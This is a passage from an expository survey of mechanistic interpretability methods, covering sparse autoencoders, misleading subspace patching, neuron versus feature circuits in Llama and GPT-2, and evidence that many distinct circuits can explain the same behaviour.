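**x̂** = **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge for using features:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The coefficient λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Suppose only feature 2 is present in our example. A dictionary entry in its direction reconstructs the activations with a penalty of 1, before multiplying by λ. Entries along the neuron axes would need two activations, with a penalty of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. An SAE trained on inputs that mostly have one feature at a time should therefore recover the three feature directions.

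The result also depends on the data. If features 2 and 3 always occurred together, their combined activations would be (−1, 0). One entry in that direction would give a sparsity penalty of 1, compared with 2 for separate entries, so the SAE would learn one feature instead of the two we put in. Training favours an economical description of the activations, which need not match the variables that the network uses.

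Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream in the middle of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

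So some directions have clear and quite abstract meanings, but the description was incomplete. The dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest one were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also write that they lack a rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's computations.

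### Random networks can score well too

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether a language model can describe its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so any features in it come from the text or from the network's design.

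For each feature, a language model wrote a description from examples, then used it to judge whether marks in a text were on the tokens that activate the feature. Scores for random and trained models were similar in many settings, though the gap was larger for the small models. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so scoring above chance required some consistent structure.

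Features in random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, even in deeper layers, whereas features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens as the layers got deeper. A random network keeps much of the structure of its input, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word, and such a feature is easy to describe.

Shi and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on several common tests.

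The two results show that a good description score is weak evidence that a model uses a feature. The same is true of neurons, since researchers score their descriptions in similar ways. Neither result shows that the features of trained models are meaningless.

### When patching a direction misleads

Another way to find a feature is to look for a direction that changes the model's answer. Suppose **h** is the activation vector on the current prompt and **h′** the vector on another prompt. Patching along a direction **v** of length 1 replaces only the part of **h** that lies along **v**:

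patched vector = **h** + (**v**·**h′** − **v**·**h**)**v**

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts **v** until the patch has the effect that a hypothesis predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that a successful patch can create a pathway that the model does not normally use.

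They illustrate this with a network of three neurons. An input of *x* gives the activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. Neuron 1 has no connection to the output, and neuron 2 is inactive on every input, so the signal travels through neuron 3.

Suppose we run the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch in values from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Patching neuron 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 gives (3, 2, 1), which also produces an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Neuron 1 differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to neuron 2, which can affect the output. A researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that this direction carries the signal, although it never does in normal use.

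Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John. They searched for the direction that represents whether the correct name comes first or second. Some attention heads pass this information to the name movers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. The table shows the fall in the log-odds of the correct name, where a fall of 100% would make the two names equally likely.

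| What the patch replaces | Fall in log-odds | Answers changed to the wrong name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is activity that does not affect the layer's output. GPT-2 Small's MLPs have 3,072 neurons but write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so there are at least 2,304 dimensions of activity in which the neurons' contributions cancel out. Removing the disconnected part should not matter if the direction carries the signal. Yet removing it eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Patching the one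 MLP direction also had a suspiciously larger effect than patching the whole MLP, which slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly argue that even a direction everyone accepts can fail the test. In the three-neuron network, the axis of neuron 3 also has a disconnected part, because raising neuron 3 by 2 and lowering neuron 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed this part and patched with what was left, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

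However, the formula for patching requires a direction of length 1, and this calculation uses a remainder of length about 0.45. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives patched activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so neuron 3 passes the test. But the misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both tests patch it. We therefore can't tell from this three-neuron network whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the network's distinction between genuine and misleading directions is artificial, since rotating the axes swaps their roles.

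Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, and they point out that the log-odds can fall by half when a probability drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is correct, but the average log-odds in this task were about 3.5. A fall of 46.7% from that level would reduce the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect even if the answer rarely changes.

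Wu and colleagues also searched layer 8's attention heads for the name's position. They found that no single head could change any answers and the two most important heads together changed fewer than 20%. They conclude that the information is spread across the heads. They may well be right, but a head that changes no answers could still shift the log-odds.

Neither team thinks that GPT-2 normally stores the name's position in the layer 8 MLP, and both find it in the residual stream. A direction found by searching for an effect needs a second test, such as patching the whole layer or trying the direction on new prompts. Wu and colleagues make the point about new prompts when discussing another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts.

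Searching for directions is riskier than searching for neurons. A neuron search in one of these MLPs chooses among 3,072 neurons, but a direction search sets 3,072 numbers, and this extra freedom makes it easier to find a combination that works for the wrong reason.

### What people find easier to recognise

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with features from a learned dictionary in two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. In three online experiments, 481 participants saw the images that most strongly activated a neuron or a feature, and had to recognise what the images had in common and apply it to new ones.

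Dictionary features were consistently easier to recognise, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. The choice of basis also affected which network seemed more interpretable, since ResNet50 ranked higher only with dictionary features.

This is better evidence than a language model's descriptions, because people had to recognise the pattern in new images. But it relies on the strongest activations and on older image networks, whose neurons may be unusually confusing. A pattern that people recognise easily also may not affect the network's output, so the experiments favour dictionary features over neurons for description but don't yet justify attributing behaviour to those features.

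### Circuits with as few neurons as SAE features

If the network spreads each relevant feature over many neurons, explaining a behaviour should take far more neurons than features. Arora and colleagues tested this on the grammar task, in which Llama 3.1 8B must choose between singular and plural verbs. They used four types of sentence, some with distracting nouns. In "The athlete that the managers", for example, the verb must agree with "managers".

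The researchers ranked the components by estimated importance, kept the top ones, and mean-ablated the rest. Faithfulness measures what fraction of the full model's log-odds the kept components preserve. If the log-odds are 4 in the full model, 0 with every component ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness is the same fraction when the researchers ablate the circuit and keep everything else. Despite its name, it should be close to 0.

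Roughly 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, when tested on sentences that the researchers had not used to choose the neurons. About the same number of SAE features was needed. The behaviour therefore depends on a very small fraction of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons, but on many more than one. The result does not rule out that a different set of 200 neurons would also be enough.

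Earlier studies had found neurons much worse than SAE features, and Arora and colleagues trace the difference to two choices. First, those studies had used the coordinates of the MLP's output as their "neurons". Each coordinate is a sum over all the neurons in the layer, and the output has no privileged basis. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the older method of estimating importance still made neurons look somewhat worse. This gap closed when the researchers used a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear on the given prompt, so it came from the estimation method rather than from the neurons.

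SAE features also have the drawback that they don't fully reconstruct the activations. Arora and colleagues therefore allowed the SAE circuits to include the reconstruction error as a component, but nobody can say what that component means. Describing the MLPs by their neurons leaves no such error.

### Neurons for the steps from Dallas to Austin

A small circuit could still consist of neurons that nobody can interpret. For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues therefore hand-picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions from the 257 important ones and sorted them into six groups. Four groups correspond to the concepts "capital", "state", "Dallas" and "Texas", and two to the actions "say a capital" and "say Austin". Researchers at Anthropic had used learned features to find the same six categories in another model.

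Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering the sixth, the "state" group, did not change the top answer at any strength tested, so the main evidence for its name is the descriptions.

The groups are small distributed codes. The "say a capital" group contains four neurons in three layers, and one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. A concept spread over several neurons can still depend heavily on one of them. Neuron 8079, one of the four in the "say a capital" group, could usually change the answer by itself.

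The researchers selected the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions, so we can't conclude that the other 234 are as easy to understand. The researchers also chose the steering strength for each group. Still, the results show that some of the steps in this answer are visible in neurons, without an SAE.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

In the best-understood example, the representation is distributed, but researchers know which neurons carry it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then later converts 14 into February. When they patched the relevant directions from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched the sum from a question about months into an unrelated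 addition, the model completed it with 14 (or sometimes 114).

The model does the addition in layer 18, using the same neurons for numbers, hours, weekdays and months. These neurons represent the sum as positions on several circles, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, numbers that end in the same digit, such as 12 and 22, share a position. On the circle with period 20, 12 and 22 have different positions.

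A different set of neurons writes to each circle. Each neuron writes in a fixed direction in the plane of its circle, by an amount that depends on its activation. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points to the position for 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. No single neuron represents 22 or does the addition.

Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find the directions that carry the sum, then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie mostly near those directions. The results of ablating these neurons are more convincing evidence, given the dispute about DAS.

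| MLP neurons left in layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
| --- | --- |
| All 14,336 | 95% |
| All except the 28 | 24% |
| Only the 28 | 86% |

As a group, the 28 neurons are necessary for most correct answers, and they can nearly replace the layer's whole MLP if the rest of the model is left intact. With only these 28 left in the layer, most errors occurred when both numbers were large, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods.

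Shilov and colleagues found many of the same neurons with a search method that doesn't use DAS. The 40 neurons with the highest first-order estimates in the layer included 17 of the 28 for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays that Feucht and colleagues had identified.

Two neurons together represent whether the sum is odd or even. They write along almost the same line, but their activations have opposite signs. Ablating both shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, such as from July to June or August. The neurons sharpen the answer, so calling them "the neurons for July" would be misleading.

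This code is distributed without being in superposition, at least on these tasks. A circle needs two dimensions, and the odd/even distinction needs only one, so the six periods take up 11 dimensions. The network uses 28 neurons for them, more than it needs. A pattern spread over many neurons is therefore no proof that the network has run out of neurons. (The same neurons may represent other things in other kinds of text, which the study did not test.)

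### Evidence about the basis and evidence about the tools

A result can favour neurons or learned features only if it compares them in the same network, using the same search method and measure. The experiments by Colin and colleagues do this, and so does the grammar task once Arora and colleagues use the better estimate for both. Their results differ because they tested different things in different kinds of network. In image networks, people recognise the meaning of a dictionary feature more easily than that of a neuron, but in Llama a list of neurons explains verb agreement in about as few parts as a list of features.

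The dispute over patched directions and the tests on random networks concern methods of analysis. They show that changing an answer, or getting a good description score, is too weak a test of what a model uses. Studying neurons instead would not automatically avoid either problem. Similarly, the gain that Arora and colleagues got from a better estimate of importance is evidence about the estimate rather than the network.

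The addition neurons suggest that we sometimes need both descriptions. We need the circles to explain what the layer computes and why the answer is 22, and we need the list of 28 neurons to show which parts of the layer produce the circles.

The most useful way to decide whether to attribute a behaviour to a neuron or a learned feature would be to compare how stable their effects are. Researchers could remove each on the same prompts, vary what else is present, and see which effect changes less. In the two-neuron network, the feature's effect changes less because we built the network around that feature, but the result could well differ between layers and behaviours in a trained model.

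## Crediting a circuit instead of a neuron

The simple network described earlier scores "cat" by multiplying A, a neuron for V shapes, by F, a neuron for fur. Because A has no effect on the score when F is off, a high score should be credited to A and F together, not to A alone. The basic argument for the circuit-level account is that when a neuron's effect depends on other parts of the network, we can credit those parts too, so that the context becomes part of the cause.

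It is hard to decide where a circuit ends. A circuit containing everything that affects the answer would often include most of the network and so explain very little. Every useful circuit therefore leaves out some parts of the network that affect the answer, and its behaviour can depend on those parts.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 Small for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The task is called indirect object identification because the correct completion, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave". The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups.

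| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at each position which word came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has already appeared |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition, using the previous-token heads |
| Inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
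| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

A name mover head would copy "John" if it attended to "John", so explaining why the answer is "Mary" also requires the heads that detect the repeated name and the heads that redirect the name mover's attention. A circuit describes how these heads interact, which a list of important parts does not.

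Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. For any set of heads *S*, *F*(*S*) is the average log-odds of the right name over the wrong one when the heads in *S* are intact and all others are mean-ablated. *C* is the circuit and *M* is the full set of heads.

| Criterion | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*) |
| Completeness | For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, *F*(*C* without *K*) is close to *F*(*M* without *K*) |
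| Minimality | For every head in the circuit, there is some *K* such that removing the head as well as *K* clearly changes *F*(*C* without *K*) |

The circuit is quite faithful. It scored about 3.1, against 3.56 for the full model, so it preserved 87% of the log-odds.

Completeness tests whether removing any set *K* of heads in the circuit *C* affects the circuit and the full model similarly. Without the backup heads, the circuit might still be faithful, but removing the three name movers would ruin it while barely affecting the full model. (Arora and colleagues' version removes the whole circuit at once, the special case where *K* is all of *C*.) With 26 heads there are about 67 million sets to try, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. The circuit and the model mostly agreed on random sets, but a search for bad cases found sets where they differed a lot, so the circuit is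 missing something.

The minimality test allows other heads to be removed when measuring a head's effect, because a backup head may have no effect until the name movers are gone. Every head passed, but the standard was low because removing a head had to change the score by only 1% of the full model's score, or about 0.04 in log-odds.

### What surrounds the circuit

Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so the MLPs kept working. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over similar sentences, which preserves some information about the form of the sentence. The circuit is sufficient under these conditions, but other conditions can give a different result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that a circuit's faithfulness score can depend on how researchers do the ablation.

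The choice of ablation also affects which circuit an automated search finds. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used ACDC, a method that works backwards from the output and deletes connections that make little difference to the predictions. With the same deletion threshold on the task with Mary and John, ACDC kept an average of 353 connections when it replaced deleted signals with their values on another prompt, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zero.

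The circuit ACDC finds even depends on the order in which it considers the heads within a layer, although their numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues varied the order in the version with replacement values, only 174 of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

A finished circuit's score also depends on which connections the test keeps. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared a strict score, which keeps only the connections that the search selected, with a looser one, which keeps every outgoing connection of any part with at least one selected connection. For the same sets of selected connections, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher with the looser score, depending on the model. A circuit can therefore look nearly perfect because of connections that the search did not select.

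The choice of prompts also matters. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the indirect-object circuit on sentences where both names appear twice. In the original account, the circuit looks for the repeated name and chooses the other one, which should fail on these sentences. The circuit did surprisingly well, and the model reused all of its heads with some additional input connections. The list of heads therefore applied to the new prompts better than the original account of how they work.

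### Keeping only the stable parts

Researchers who search for a circuit have to choose example inputs, and swapping a few of these for equally good ones can change which circuit they find. To reduce this problem, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeatedly delete some of the examples at random and run the search on the rest. In their main tests on images, they delete each example with a probability of 60%, repeat the process 1,000 times, and keep a part of the network only if they can be confident that the search selects it more than 95% of the time.

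At those settings, there is a mathematical guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not change which parts the procedure certifies. Larger example sets allow guarantees that cover more changes.

The procedure made circuits smaller. For the indirect-object task, the circuit from a standard method needed 30% of GPT-2 Small's connections to choose the right name every time, while the certified circuit needed 13%. In an image network's circuit for digital watches, the procedure dropped neurons that mostly responded to hands and wrists. Hands and wrists often appear in pictures of watches, so an unlucky choice of examples can make them look like part of the concept.

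Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits are more accurate, but this is weak evidence that they explain the network better. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails isn't reproducing the network's behaviour on those pictures. Each circuit was also tested only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that gave that class as its answer for every picture would get a perfect score.

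The guarantee is that a small change to the examples won't change the search procedure's result. It doesn't rule out other circuits that would do equally well.

### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Knowing for certain how many circuits would do equally well requires trying them all, which is feasible only in a tiny network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

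Most of these circuits could also be interpreted in several ways. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two algorithms have different intermediate steps. The researchers looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations. They found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they swapped the neurons' values between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

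Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

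The count of 85 perfect circuits overstates the number of separate mechanisms, because adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit produces another one, and the count doesn't exclude such cases. The conflicting interpretations are a more serious problem, because they describe different computations. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise. A neuron in a language model responds to a vast range of inputs, which should rule out many more interpretations.

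### Two circuits with 4% overlap

Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. In these tests, they set every signal outside the circuit to zero.

| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
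| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in either circuit. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of tasks, pairs of circuits had accuracies of 91–100% and overlaps of 5–11%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several distinct circuits support the task during the model's normal operation. They distinguish this from the backup heads, which mostly take over after damage. But the table's last column is hard to reconcile with two independent circuits. B can do the task perfectly by itself, and the model without A still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections, yet accuracy falls to about chance. Either the 96 connections that B shares with A are crucial, or the tens of thousands of connections outside both circuits interfere with what is left of B.

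There is other evidence for a shared core. In 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits used 7,382 different connections in total, and 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues emphasise how small that number is, but chance would produce practically no connections common to all 20 circuits. These 11 alone were also enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time.

Three connections were enough for 86.7% accuracy. Removing them from the other circuits reduced average accuracy to 52%. A search that was not allowed to use them found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

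When the task was split in two according to which name comes first, searches on each half found sparse circuits that worked well without the three connections. However, splitting the task makes it easier. If the right answer is always the first name, a circuit can succeed by copying that name, without identifying which name is repeated. This result therefore doesn't show that the model has another way to do the full task.

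### How three connections can find the right name

The three connections form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in layer 10, and then to the output. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, that head is a negative name mover, which normally makes the right answer less likely.

One possible explanation is that the chain gives the head information about which words are present but not about where to attend. The head may then attend about equally to every position and lower the score of every name it finds. Since "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the score of "John" falls further, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, these connections solve the task by counting names, which is very different from what the head does in the full model. A circuit can be highly accurate in isolation and still poorly explain how the model gets its answer.

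Accuracy is also a lenient criterion, because the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one. Suppose ten parts each add 1 to the log-odds of "Mary", and the total without them is −2.5. Any three of the ten are enough for the right answer, so there are 120 circuits of three parts, many pairs of which share no parts. The model uses all ten and has log-odds of 7.5, while a circuit of three has log-odds of only 0.5 and still has perfect accuracy.

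Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the parts' contributions roughly add up and the right answer has some lead, a large enough network will contain many circuits that make the same choice but overlap very little. Another of their experiments, which used a different search method, suggests that the amount of overlap depends on what the circuits are required to reproduce. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution.

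### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits with different connections can still work in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this idea on another task. It shares an author with Chen and colleagues' paper but isn't a reply to it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which a model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control set that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

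The circuits found for rare and common words differed, but most of the variation came from the search used to find them. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different frequency bands shared only 37% of their connections on average, and circuits from separate searches on the same band shared only 39%.

The researchers then took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added the ones specific to a single band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others. If the added connections had been specialised for one band, such as rare words, they should have helped much less with common words.

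A core of connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions seems to account for most of a circuit's accuracy. In every model except the smallest, this core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the connections common to all five conditions and a full circuit. The stable connections also include most of the connections in a known copying mechanism, in which one kind of head records the previous word and another uses that record to find what came next. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

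These findings are good evidence that differences between circuits needn't reflect differences in how the model handles the inputs. However, circuits didn't always transfer so well between bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were right 92% of the time on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were right only 72% of the time on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rare words.

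They also swapped the residual stream between prompts from different bands, and the model almost always gave the answer that belonged to the swapped-in stream. This is weaker evidence of a single mechanism, because the swaps worked best in late layers (the last layer in some models). By then the stream largely contains the answer, so swapping it would work however the model had found it.

To check that their tests can detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six networks that did the two jobs with different parts, the tests detected the difference every time. But these two mechanisms produce different answers, and two separate mechanisms that both copied correctly would pass the transfer tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave open whether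 the models contain several independent pathways. The "one mechanism" in the title is therefore plausible but not established.

### From "Scar" to "Simba"

The same questions arise for small groups of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a demonstration from Cammarata's essay on readable neurons. Asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar", the villain who kills Simba's father. When researchers removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, the probability was 0.91.

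The demonstration shows that the group of 18 neurons matters, but not whether the model needs all of them or whether other neurons would work as well. Yavuz investigated this in a small single-author preprint. The original model was too large for his hardware, so he studied groups of 12 neurons in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, and he tested every one.

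In Yavuz's first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options. For each question, he chose the 12 neurons whose removal seemed to matter most. Setting all 12 to zero lowered the log-odds of the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on reworded questions and on ten new ones.

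Yavuz went beyond that evidence, which would satisfy most researchers, and replaced the neurons' activations with their values on *other* capital questions. The log-odds hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question so, as with the patch from the Oakland question, they can't explain why the model chooses Paris over Stockholm. The neurons may help the model answer questions about capitals, or any question with two options.

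His second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz patched in activations from a question about the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and checked whether the model now favoured "Simba". He used only questions that the model normally answers correctly.

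| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions where patching all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions where patching 12 random neurons did | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons needed for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Fewest neurons needed, range over all questions that changed | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
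| Changed questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each worked | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

So the full group was never necessary for changing the answer. The groups were also fairly specific to their questions. When Yavuz reworded a question, the subsets ranked almost identically by effect (the typical rank correlation was 0.97 or 0.98, depending on the model, where 1 means an identical order). On a different two-step question, the same neurons typically removed only 9–18% of the right answer's lead.

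When Yavuz patched in activations from an unrelated two-step question, the right answer typically lost 85–92% of its lead. Patching from the matching first step reduced the lead by 152–189%, enough to put "Simba" ahead. About half of the shift was therefore disruption that doesn't depend on supplying the right intermediate answer.

### What the separate subsets show

The last row of the table is evidence that the two groups of neurons are not redundant ways of producing "Scar". If they were redundant, disturbing one would leave the answer unchanged. Disturbing either one changes the answer to "Simba", so "Scar" depends on both groups staying close to their normal activations.

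The number of such subsets also depends on the size of the right answer's lead. Suppose that patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. If the lead is 2.5, patching any three neurons removes it, and another three can be chosen from the remaining nine. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, so any two subsets of the 12 that remove it must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact numbers mean little.

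The study has other limits. Yavuz preselected the 12 neurons mostly for their individual effects, so he could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. He changed activations only at the last position, used only one random group per question, and didn't check what the model wrote when he patched the separate subsets. Still, his main practical lesson seems right that comparing with random neurons isn't enough and researchers should also try values from similar questions.

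### "A circuit" or "the circuit"?

Two circuits that barely overlap can both pass the same tests for several reasons. We could distinguish some of these reasons by removing only the connections unique to one circuit. The table shows the results we would expect in simple cases.

| Why circuits A and B both work | Remove only A's own connections | Remove A's and B's own connections |
| --- | --- | --- |
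| They are separate routes to the answer | The answer survives | The answer fails |
| The connections they share do the work | The answer survives | The answer survives |
| Many parts each add a little | The log-odds fall somewhat | The log-odds fall further |

For Chen and colleagues' circuits, this would mean removing A's 1,062 unshared connections, then B's 1,193 as well, and leaving the 96 shared ones in place. They removed the whole of A, so we can't tell from their result whether the damage came from the shared connections.

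In all three cases, A can still choose the right name when everything else is set to zero, and finding B doesn't refute that. But we can't infer that the model needs A, or that A normally produces the answer. Non-uniqueness therefore mainly undermines calling A "the circuit" rather than "a circuit".

It can also weaken the case for crediting A. If A is one of many samples from a large pool of parts that each add a little, the credit belongs to the whole pool. If the connections that A and B share produce most of the behaviour, those connections deserve most of the credit, and the rest of A contributes little. A and B each deserve credit as distinct mechanisms only if they are separate routes to the behaviour.

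Whether a circuit needs to be unique depends on what it is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. One reliable circuit could be enough to steer an answer. But removing an ability from a model requires finding every route to it, because any that remains could restore the behaviour.

They also compare the problem to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The comparison may be too pessimistic for neural networks. Two accounts that place a computation in different neurons usually predict different results if we ablate some of those neurons, so we can often decide between them with a further experiment.
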